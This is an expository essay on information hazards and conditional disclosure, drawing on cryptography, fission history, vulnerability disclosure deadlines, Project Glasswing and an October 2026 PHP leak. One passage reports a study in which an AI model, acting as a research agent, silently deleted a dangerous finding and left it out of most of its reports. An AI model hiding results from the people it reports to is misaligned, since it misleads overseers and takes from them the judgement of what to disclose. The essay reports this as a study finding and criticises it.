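# Withholding dangerous discoveries and releasing them only to verified parties

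## What is an information hazard, and what does conditional disclosure mean?

Conditional disclosure means releasing a research result only to people who meet a stated condition, such as proving who they are or that they understand the subject. Suppose a mathematician finds a fast way to split very large numbers into their prime factors. Much of the encryption on the internet is safe only because nobody can do this quickly. Banks and software makers need her result so they can switch to other methods in time, but thieves could use it to read the traffic of any bank that hasn't switched. If she publishes, both groups get the result on the same day, but if she keeps quiet, the banks will carry on as before and a thief may be the next person to find it.

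Her result is dual-use, meaning people can use it for good or harm. In a conditional disclosure scheme, she would be the discloser (the party that holds the withheld result). A bank that asked her for it would be a recipient.

### Bostrom's definition

The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or could spread, and either does harm itself or lets somebody do harm. The word "true" excludes lies and mistakes, whose harms are more obvious. Because the definition requires only a risk, a paper on a technology that looks dangerous is an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe, as the research group Convergence Analysis points out in a summary of the concept. The term would cover all of biology if it could be used without a specific reason to expect harm.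 For cases where nobody has such a reason, the group suggests the weaker phrase "potential information hazard."

Bostrom distinguished six modes in which information travels, including data and ideas. Suppose a bakery has a prized loaf. The exact recipe, with weights and oven times, is a *data hazard* to the bakery because anyone who copies it can bake the loaf. The fact that the dough rests overnight in the cold is an *idea hazard* because a rival who hears it, even without the recipe, can work out the rest with a few weeks of trial batches. Bostrom's example of an idea hazard is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, and he adds that showing something is possible can make others more likely to repeat it.

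An *attention hazard* arises when drawing attention to information makes harm more likely, even if the information is already public. A bakery's secret recipe could sit in a library cookbook for forty years without hurting the bakery until a newspaper names the page. Bostrom argues that anyone looking for a way to do harm has a vast number of avenues to search, and pointing out the promising ones shortens the search. Clumsy attempts at secrecy can also draw attention. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

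A *template hazard* arises when people copy an example, sometimes without noticing, as when an apprentice picks up the head baker's habit of arriving late. A *signaling hazard* arises when an act reveals something about the person who does it. If the baker halves his prices every afternoon, customers infer that trade is bad. An *evocation hazard* arises from how information is presented. A loving description of the warm crust sends a dieter to the shop even though a list of ingredients left him unmoved.

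For someone withholding a dangerous result, the distinction between data hazards and idea hazards probably matters most. Keeping the method secret addresses the data hazard but not the idea hazard, because capable attackers can learn just from the announcement that an attack exists and is worth searching for.

Bostrom also sorted information hazards by the harm they do. Conditional disclosure is mostly meant to limit what he called *enemy hazards*, where an adversary grows stronger by learning something.

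### Exfohazards

Bostrom's definition covers both film spoilers and weapon blueprints, but some people have since narrowed the short form "infohazard" to information that hurts the person who learns it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, wanted to keep the word for that narrow sense and find another for the rest. In *Don't use infohazard for collectively destructive info*, he asked readers to imagine a cheap way to make nuclear weapons out of household materials. Knowing the method would not hurt the average person, who might even profit by using or selling it, but society would still prefer that nobody knew it. A spoiler does fit the narrow sense, since someone halfway through a novel might pay a penny not to hear it.

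Yudkowsky worried that "infohazard" had picked up mystical overtones from information that harms the person who knows it, and that these would carry over to a much more ordinary sort of secret. He considered "malinfo" and "sociohazard", preferred another user's "outfohazard", and then found himself turning that into "exfohazard". Some writers on AI safety adopted the word. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* defines it as information that has bad outcomes once a large fraction of society knows it. Others saw no need for the new term. One reply to Yudkowsky objected that people in biodefense already use "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense and that the narrow sense is uncommon.

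The two terms can be used together, with "information hazard" for the whole class and "exfohazard" for information that is harmless to the person who knows it but dangerous if widely known. A reader will try to avoid a spoiler, but a discloser can't count on people to avoid an exfohazard, because those who ask for it may well expect to gain from it. The discloser therefore needs another basis for deciding whom to tell.

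### From abandoning the research to publishing everything

The most restrictive choice is not to do the research at all. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) supports this choice in fields where the information hazards are great enough, and gives as an example the biological weapons research that the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits.

Under total secrecy, the researcher tells nobody about the result. The physicist Leo Szilard worked out in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and the next year he filed a secret patent to keep the idea from spreading. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, put AI models in a comparable position. Each model played an autonomous research agent that had just verified a finding, fast factoring in one version, and had to report to an organization whose reports often leaked to the military. The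 models were not told that the finding was dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left it out of 93% of its reports, and in 57% of the episodes it deleted the result and did not report it. Three other models, Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted anything and always disclosed the deletion when they did. Silent deletion keeps a finding from both attackers and defenders, and it prevents anyone from judging whether the deletion was wise.

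A researcher can also tell a government, and governments have legal powers over such results. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites two American laws: the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapons design information secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government forbid publication of a patent application that bears on national security. The same work proposes that high-risk AI researchers submit their results to an authority before publishing. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, described a less open arrangement, likening the US National Security Agency's part in the alarm over AI and encryption to "a secret regulatory regime". *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a RAND guide by Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), includes an expert adviser's warning that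 information is very difficult to control further after a government has it, even on a need-to-know basis.

Sharing findings with vetted people brings in experts outside government. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* recommends this for sufficiently sensitive findings. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a stricter version for sensitive research with AI. Trusted institutions would have to pass identity checks, accept detailed audits of their use, and work only through monitored cloud services.

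Another choice is to publish the claim without the method. In 2013 researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin and, with the journal's agreement, kept its genetic sequence out of public databases because no antitoxin for it existed. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) observe in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that withholding the sequence also severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment.

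Delayed publication gives defenders time to act before the public learns of a discovery. Software researchers do this through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, telling those who can fix a flaw first and the public after a set delay. The most open option is to publish everything immediately, and Bostrom has some sympathy for it. He writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms.

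The RAND guide turns part of this range into a procedure. Researchers score a project from 1 to 5 for the likelihood of misuse and from 1 to 5 for the consequences, and a five-by-five grid converts the scores into a recommendation:

- go ahead without restriction;
- publish, but leave out hazardous parts such as the methodology;
- share the results only with selected people who need to know;
- do not do the research.

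For instance, a project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 should proceed and be published without its methods. Atanda and colleagues concede that the grid is coarse for rare disasters. A 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can fall in the same box, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold.

Conditional disclosure falls in the middle of the range, close to telling vetted people, but it requires more than personal trust. The discloser states a condition beforehand, and recipients must meet it before they see anything. The discloser can also combine this approach with nearby options. The mathematician could announce that fast factoring is possible, give the method to any bank that passes her test, and publish the whole proof two years later.

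Lewis and colleagues give a good reason for working in this middle ground. They argue that the hazard depends on who holds the information as well as on what it is, so the ways of handling it do not fall on a single scale from openness to secrecy. A rogue state may be able to use information that a would-be bioterrorist cannot use for lack of money, equipment or practical skill. Lewis and colleagues advise choosing the form of release that gives good actors the largest advantage over bad ones, and they list verifying who gets access as one option.

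### What a scheme may have to verify

A discloser may not have the result they claim, either because they are bluffing or because they are honestly wrong. The botulinum researchers seem to have been wrong. Lewis and colleagues report that when other laboratories received strains of the organism, their tests contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins, and an existing antitoxin worked. Secrecy had made the error harder to catch. It can also protect people who have something embarrassing to hide. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a "disclosure ladder" for research on making AI systems safe. It allows researchers to withhold hazardous material but warns that, without a procedure for deciding, the exception could become "a cover for selective opacity".

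One condition for disclosure is **whether the recipient understands the discovery**. A bank whose staff cannot follow the mathematics will not be able to use it to defend the bank, and may mishandle it. Understanding also affects how much a disclosure adds to the danger, since a recipient who has already worked out most of a result learns little from the rest. But a recipient who understands the discovery isn't necessarily trustworthy. A cryptographer can use the same skill to repair a system or attack it, so a scheme that checked only for skill would admit the most capable attackers as well as defenders.

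Disclosure depends partly on **whether the discloser can trust the recipient** not to misuse the result or let it leak. Identity checks and audits are the formal approach. *Don't share information exfohazardous on others' AI risk* suggests an informal one, a personal rule against passing on exfohazards that other alignment researchers have confided. The rule does not cover anything the recipient already knew or later discovers alone. Otherwise, someone could forbid people to mention birds by declaring birds an exfohazard. Hearing a secret does not make someone who keeps the rule more likely to spread it, so that person is mostly safe to tell. But outsiders cannot easily see whether a recipient is keeping the rule, or when the recipient first had the idea.

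One contributor to the discussion of *Publishing alignment research and infohazards* has a hunch that very few sites, security protocols or vetting methods could keep out a determined government, so a restricted circle would end up sharing its secrets with the most capable and dangerous organizations. This objection is serious if the feared attacker is an intelligence agency, but weaker if the discloser mainly wants to keep a method away from criminals of ordinary ability.

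### Arrow's information paradox

Conditional disclosure is difficult even when the discloser is honest and the recipient is trustworthy. Arrow (1962) observed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for nothing. He cannot hand it back as he could a coat he had tried on. The bank in the factoring example would like to see the method before it spends a fortune replacing its encryption, but once it has seen the method, the mathematician can no longer set conditions for disclosing it.

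Arrow suggested that buyers might judge a piece of information by the average past value of information in the same class. This could lead them to dismiss a dangerous discovery that is real. For example, a bank that followed this rule and heard mostly from cranks claiming to have broken its encryption would ignore the one person who had done it.

The discloser, for her part, cannot take the information back. Arrow noted that any single buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and so destroy the seller's monopoly. Legal protection helps only in part, because using information tends to reveal it and employees take it with them when they change firms. Arrow also saw an advantage in this difficulty of ownership, because once information exists, it is efficient to give it to everyone free of charge, provided that passing it on costs nothing. For a dangerous result, the same difficulty is the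 hazard, since an attack can be copied as easily as a useful invention.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else, offer a way around the buyer's difficulty. The mathematician could prove that she can factor large numbers without revealing her method, and a bank might replace its encryption based on that proof alone. But a recipient who has to build a defense against the particular method still needs to see it, and from then on the discloser relies on the recipient's good faith.

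## When does keeping a discovery secret help, and for how long?

Secrecy protects people only if somebody uses the delay to prepare. Suppose a mathematician discovers a fast factoring method and tells nobody. Banks won't replace their encryption any sooner, and they will be just as vulnerable to a thief who works out the same method two years later. If she tells only the banks' engineers, they can work on replacing the encryption while the method stays secret.

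A researcher deciding whether to keep a discovery secret has to ask first whether any defense exists, and then whether the people who would build it need her method, as antitoxin researchers needed the botulinum sequence, or only need to know that a method exists, as the banks do. Secrecy does harm when it keeps a result from more defenders than attackers. Otherwise, the defenders have until someone else makes the same discovery to build their defense.

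### A simple model of the race

Let *r* be the combined rate at which other people would find the result, in finds per year, and let *D* be the number of years the defenders need. Assume that the rate stays constant and that each team works independently. The chance that nobody finds the result during a short stretch of time *dt* is then 1 − *r dt*. Multiplying those chances over all the short stretches in *D* years gives

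P(the secret lasts long enough) = exp(−*rD*)

Suppose ten teams could find the factoring method, each at a rate of 0.2 a year, or once every five years on average. Their combined rate is 2 a year. If the banks need half a year, *rD* is 1 and the secret has a 37% chance of lasting long enough. If the mathematician then announces that fast factoring is possible and ten more teams start looking, the rate doubles to 4 a year and the chance falls to about 14%. To get back to 37%, the banks would have to finish in three months.

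The announcement may still be the right choice. Banks that hear nothing might take three years to replace their encryption, and at the original rate of rediscovery a secret lasts that long only 0.25% of the time. An announcement improves the defenders' odds of finishing in time whenever it shortens their work by a larger factor than it raises that rate.

The model treats every rediscovery as a disaster, which is too pessimistic. If only one in ten of the teams would misuse the method or publish it, the rate of harmful rediscovery is 0.2 a year, and the half-year secret holds 90% of the time. But the model also leaves out leaks and theft, which conditional disclosure makes more likely because more people know the method. A hundred recipients, each with a 2% chance a year of leaking the method or losing it to a hacker, add about 2 a year to the rate, as much as the ten extra teams do.

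The forum post *My Mental Model of Infohazards* takes this worry to its extreme, arguing that the only stable numbers of people who can know a secret are zero, one and everyone. It concludes that anybody who suspects that one other person knows a hazard should make it public after some responsible disclosure process with the local government. The author concedes that "permanently stable" is different from "stable for a long time". The argument is much weaker against a secret with an end date, such as the six months the banks need.

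Differences in skill between teams are harder to handle. The formula uses only the sum of the teams' discovery rates, but a discloser rarely knows that sum, and the most capable team may also be the most hostile. Suppose she thinks the problem is equally likely to be hard for outsiders (0.5 discoveries a year) or easy (3.5 a year). Her chance of keeping the secret for half a year is 48% overall, but only 17% if the problem is easy. Teams also read the same papers and use the same tools, so their discoveries tend to come in clusters, which a model with a constant rate leaves out.

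### How often people rediscover software flaws

The best counts of how often outsiders rediscover a secret come from software. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), examined more than 200 exploits, pieces of code that use a flaw to break into a system. The data covered 2002 to 2016 and came from a group that RAND called BUSBY. For a typical stockpile of secret flaws, outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% within 90 days, about 5.7% within a year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years. If the rate of 5.7% a year held for the factoring method, the method would have a 97% chance of staying secret for half a year.

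Ablon and Bogart saw arguments for and against governments keeping such flaws secret. Low overlap could make keeping a flaw seem tolerable, either because flaws are so plentiful that fixing one protects people only a little, or because they are so hard to find that an adversary probably lacks this one. But the overlap is not zero, and someone who thinks the consequences are severe enough could conclude that any chance of an adversary finding the same flaw is reason to disclose it.

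Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* called the dataset small and potentially idiosyncratic. The RAND figures also count only flaws that became public, so they would not include a foreign intelligence service that found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret, which is the kind of rediscovery a government has most reason to fear.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got higher rates from a different kind of record. They examined 2,679 flaws reported to software makers and found that at least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These figures come from a revised version, issued after they discovered that Google's own testing software had automatically generated many of the Chrome duplicates.

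The two studies measure different things. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports without setting a time limit, such as a year, and people mostly stop reporting a flaw once the software's maker fixes it. For Chrome, only 10 of the 195 rediscovered flaws had their first duplicate report more than six months after the original. Ablon and Bogart suggest that groups who build exploits privately look for different flaws, and use different methods, from people who report flaws publicly. As an example of discoveries clustering in time, Herr and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library that went unnoticed for three years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other.

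The older rates predate AI systems that search for flaws and are now a poor guide. In April 2026 the Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman reported that different groups were sending in the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix (Greg KH, 2026, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). He was replying to a Red Hat engineer who had seen groups using AI do the same. In May a developer of the file-sharing software Samba estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported more than once (Bagnall, 2026, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). That is one person's estimate for one project, and it isn't an annual rate. The Linux kernel documentation now tells anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public.

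An episode that October showed how briefly a discovery may stay secret. According to *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, within six weeks of each other. Attackers were trying it out by October 17, four days before the patches were released (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). A small team of maintainers had known of the bug two years earlier, but it was not fixed while it stayed secret (Ferreira, 2026, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*).

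In terms of the model, *r* has risen and *D* has not fallen. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 distinct people and groups credited with finding flaws in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. In a sample of reports handled by one large disclosure program, the median time from report to fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Keeping the best AI models from the public holds *r* down only briefly, because models that anyone can download match the scores of closed ones on security benchmarks about eight months later.

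Rediscovery by AI is still uneven. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested whether three other models could find six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model when given the files that contained them. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude Opus model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. The models usually committed early to a different plausible fault in the same file.

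Repeated scans do find more flaws, though. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested models on flaws that AI systems had already discovered, and four scans by one model found about 12 to 20 more of them than a single scan. Spreading the scans over several models found still more, because the models miss partly different flaws. A discloser who tries one model on her problem and sees it fail therefore learns rather little about *r*.

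Attacks are not yet coming noticeably sooner, despite the rise in duplicate reports. Lbath and colleagues found that, for flaws the US government lists as exploited, the median delay between publication and listing was two to five days in every year since 2022. They could not tell whether this is because defenders are coping or because attackers have yet to use these systems at scale.

### Where publication helps defenders, and where it helps attackers

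Computer security has a strong tradition of publishing flaws, at least after the software's maker has had time to respond. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn other fields against adopting this practice without checking that the reasons for it still apply. They ask how much a publication adds to what attackers and defenders would have learned anyway, whether each group could use it, whether a good defense exists, and how difficult or expensive that defense would be to spread.

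Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it worldwide. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret does less to stop them.

Flaws in door locks are hard to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing physical locks in building after building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Some viruses are even harder to defend against, because nobody has managed to make a vaccine for them. Shevlane and Dafoe ask what would have happened if somebody had published uranium enrichment research in the 1960s. India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities, and the research would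 not have helped anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

Shevlane and Dafoe place much AI research nearer to locks than to software, which is easier to patch. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which no one can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research worsens misuse in a significant fraction of cases, though they leave the other benefits of open science to be weighed separately.

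Publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to use the result but not enough to discover it. It is therefore more useful for a discloser to ask which attackers could rediscover her method than whether any could. An intelligence agency may well do so, but a gang of card thieves almost certainly won't. Lewis and colleagues argue that in biology, an easily found hazard can be shared widely if the only plausible attackers are few and highly sophisticated, since they probably know it already. If the attackers are many and unskilled, publishing even an easy insight is risky, because many of them would never have found it alone.

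Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, because if every group reasons that way, they all publish. They want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should adopt. That is sound advice for setting norms, but it doesn't change the odds for a researcher whose field has no norm, so she still has to account for other groups in *r*.

### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

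Physicists faced this problem on the eve of the Second World War. In January 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin published evidence that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them. Szilard, who had foreseen the chain reaction six years earlier, saw that a bomb might be possible if each split released more than one new neutron. On February 2 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, warned him that such bombs would be especially dangerous in the hands of certain governments, and raised the idea of not publishing. He also pressed Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi agreed despite disliking secrecy. In March both Szilard's group and Fermi's found the extra neutrons, and they asked *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers.

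Joliot didn't wait, and his group's paper on the same finding appeared in *Nature* on March 18. At the end of the month Szilard's allies cabled a fuller proposal, in which laboratories would send papers to journals to establish priority but the journals wouldn't print them. Joliot and his colleagues replied that the idea was reasonable but too late, since the American press had already heard about related work. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, and the Columbia papers also came out. Within about a week, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had alerted German officials to the possibilities of uranium.

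Joliot's refusal alone had ended the pact. This was an early case of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several parties decides for all of them. But Szilard probably lost little time because of it. At least three groups had found the neutrons within a few weeks of one another, which puts *r* in the dozens per year, and a bomb was six years away.

American physicists had more success in 1940. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a National Research Council committee that could advise them to delay publication. The arrangement was voluntary, and it worked partly because authors kept their original submission dates and so did not lose credit by waiting. Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper that year pointing toward what became plutonium, but *Physical Review* did not publish it until 1946.

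The most valuable secret of that year may have been the Columbia group's finding that sufficiently pure graphite could be used in a reactor, which needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Szilard wanted to withhold the result. Fermi objected, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg made a similar measurement and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, apparently because his sample contained impurities. The German project relied on heavy water instead, most of it from a single plant in Norway that the Allies sabotaged and bombed. Fermi's graphite reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, while the German physicists had still not achieved a chain reaction when the war ended.

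If the Columbia figure had been published, Bothe would have had good reason to check his graphite. It is uncertain how much the secrecy set Germany back. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the impurity problem in 1941, and the historian Mark Walker has argued that army officials chose heavy water because purer graphite looked too expensive. The project was also short of money and official priority. The secret may have delayed it by years, or it may only have confirmed a choice the army would have made anyway because of cost.

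Withholding research also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The model leaves out theft, even though Soviet spies supplied far more than Flerov could infer.

### Does the fission case carry over?

Google researchers found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break a common kind of encryption, and they published a proof that they had it while hiding the details. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, written in spring 2026, the computer scientist Aaronson compared this to 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need and did not publish the result. Physicists had been publishing openly on fission only the year before, and Aaronson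 wondered whether quantum computing was about to make the same shift from open publication to secrecy.

The cryptography and security experts he most respects, whom he doesn't name, objected strongly. By his account, they replied that they have decades of experience with this and that "the answer is that you publish." They added that if publication terrified people still using vulnerable systems, perhaps that needed to happen.

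The experts seem to be right on this point. Frisch and Peierls had no defence to offer, since nothing protects a city from an atomic bomb, and the time gained by secrecy in 1940 went into building the weapon first. Today's encryption does have a replacement. Its users have been slow to install it mainly because they feel no urgency, and a frightening paper can change that. No attacker could run Google's method when it appeared, because the machine it requires did not exist. Publishing the method would have shortened *D* without giving thieves anything they could use that year.

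That last advantage disappears if an attack runs on ordinary computers. Attackers could then use the method the day it is published, while replacing encryption across banks, phones and power stations takes years. The experts' decades of experience come largely from flaws that a vendor can patch in weeks, and Shevlane and Dafoe's warning about borrowed habits applies to them too. Someone who finds such an attack has a good case for telling defenders before the public.

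She can't count on much time, however. Aaronson doubted that Google's secrecy would help for long, because other groups knew that a better method existed and might soon find it. Others matched Google's result about two months later. If that pace were typical, *r* would be about 6 a year, and a secret would last half a year only 5% of the time. One case can't establish a rate. But in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, so at least one attack of the more dangerous kind may have had two discoverers before the public heard of it.

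## How does computer security tell those who can fix a flaw first?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the most common form of conditional disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw reports it first to those who can fix it, usually only the software's maker.

Suppose a researcher notices that a clinic's booking website will show her any patient's record if she changes one number in the web address. She reports this privately to the company that makes the software and includes the steps to repeat it. An engineer there follows the steps, confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is. Both sides then keep the flaw secret while the company writes a patch, a period called the embargo. If other companies use the same code, she or a go-between tells them too. On an agreed day, the company releases the patch with a short public notice. Some weeks later, when most clinics have had time to install the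 patch, she publishes the details.

She doesn't have to trust the company much, because it writes the booking software and could already read the records. Arrow's paradox is hardly a problem for her either, because she gives the information away, the company can check it in an afternoon, and she can still publish it.

### Why researchers set deadlines

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, founded after a worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, at first took reports of software flaws in confidence and generally waited for the maker to produce a fix before publishing them. Some makers took a very long time, and impatient researchers began to post full details of flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which opened in 1993. They argued that a company has little reason to pay for repairs its customers don't know they need. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security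 manager at Microsoft, called this practice "information anarchy" and blamed published attack code for helping the people who wrote that year's worms.

Deadlines were a compromise between the two camps. The maker gets a head start, but the researcher publishes when it runs out, with or without a patch. CERT/CC adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in software from Google and other companies, has used 90 days since it began in 2014. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 describes how makers should receive reports and publish notices but sets no deadline.

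Some evidence suggests that publishing a flaw leads software makers to patch it sooner. In 2010, the economist Ashish Arora and colleagues studied patch records and found that once a flaw was public, the software's maker was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Anthropic describes the usual industry practice as publishing after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The company followed this practice until its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced much shorter limits in November.

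| Policy | Longest wait if there is no patch | Wait for details after a patch | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | no fixed period | case by case |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 30 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic, reports sent in 2026 | 90 days | 45 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic, reports sent from January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 30 days | 7 days |

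Anthropic's reason is the rise in rediscovery. The company no longer expects a reported flaw to stay private for months.

Makers may not be able to keep up. If serious flaws take as long to fix as those Lbath and colleagues sampled, at least half will be public for two months or more before a patch exists. Anthropic hopes to prevent this by sending a patch or a stopgap with its reports where it can. It will also negotiate a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard.

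Deadlines are also flexible in practice. When Anthropic announced the new deadlines, it was still holding reports of serious flaws that had passed the old one, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one.

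Both secrecy and full disclosure still have supporters. Those who favor secrecy can point out that many users never install patches, so publishing a flaw only helps attackers target them. Arghire reported that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP when the October fixes came out. Those who favor full disclosure reply that users have a right to protect themselves, for instance by switching off the faulty feature, and that an embargo leaves them exposed without knowing it. Deadlines put pressure on slow makers but don't help the clinic that never updates its booking software.

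### Project Glasswing and its ledger

AI can now find flaws faster than people can check and repair them. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model, so they could search important software for flaws before attackers did. The company also searches open-source software itself. Anyone can read the code of such software, and its maintainers are often volunteers.

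By November 2 these searches had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic says that human review limits the pace, and that the company is holding some confirmed flaws because it has not had the capacity to report them.

The security company VulnCheck went through the dashboard's ledger, which had 7,349 entries. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives its count:

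- 217 marked fixed
- 4,866 more reported to maintainers
- 193 not yet reported
- 1,654 duplicates
- 419 withdrawn

Anthropic's own total for patched flaws is 629. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compared this total with the smaller figure and found that it counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The total is still only 12% of the 5,087 reports sent. Many of those reports were recent, so the share should rise, but VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that the ledger had gained 4,613 entries in two months but only 15 fixes.

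The glossary of Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "duplicate" as a flaw that Anthropic itself had listed twice. An entry counts as withdrawn if somebody else already knew of the flaw. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, also took the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, which seems to be a misreading.

The evidence better supports the complaint about overworked maintainers. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went out without the outside firms' check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck found that of the 34 published so far, curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and left nine undecided. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity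 only in public, in effect returning to full disclosure for all but its most serious flaws. Cornelißen attributes the change to the number of reports arriving.

The ledger also lets anyone check that a report has not changed since Anthropic first recorded it. Before publishing a report, Anthropic runs the text through a function that turns it into a short code called a hash, and posts the hash in the ledger. Changing a single letter of the report would produce a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backward from the hash to the text. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic posts the report, and anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. The ledger shows only the hash and a date until Anthropic notifies the maintainer, and then it also shows the severity. The project's name appears only when the disclosure period ends, so an attacker who reads the ledger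 before then doesn't learn which software to target.

The hashes are weaker proof than they may look. The date beside each one comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared online, so a doubter needs a dated copy of the ledger. A hash also can't show that a flaw is real, and if Anthropic withdraws an entry before publishing it, outsiders never learn what it was. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company would not release details and "just says 'trust us'". The hashes should eventually settle whether Anthropic had the reports it says it had, but readers can't use them today to work out how many of the unpublished flaws matter.

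### The PHP leak of October 2026

PHP runs about 70% of websites, and its maintainers needed ten weeks of secrecy to repair it. They very nearly got them.

In 2024, a developer working for the PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, noticed the first signs of a memory problem while fixing something else. Nobody could show a way to attack it, and each proposed fix risked breaking other people's software. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure". No outsider had reported the flaw, so the team had no deadline.

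On August 11, 2026, twelve days into an audit that was part of an OpenAI program, the security firm Calif reported that a stranger could use the flaw to run code on a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and another firm, Wiz, reported it on August 24. The repair became the Foundation's top priority. The developers changed 390 files and finished on October 18, four days before the planned release.

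On October 20, an anonymous post about the flaws appeared on the forum Hacker News. It soon came down, but screenshots were already circulating. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, remarking that "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday at 11am ET". In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) blames several people who chose not to wait. The PHP security team brought the release forward by a day.

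The leak spread much more alarm than useful advice. According to Daubois, the stopgap that people repeated most often protected against only one of the two flaws, and none of the accounts he read mentioned the measure that the official notice listed first for the other. A shop owner who followed the rumors on Tuesday night could have wrongly believed her website was safe. Official warnings were more useful. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reported that the European Union's computer emergency team told organizations to prepare to patch, and to consider disconnecting exposed systems from the internet if they couldn't patch them.

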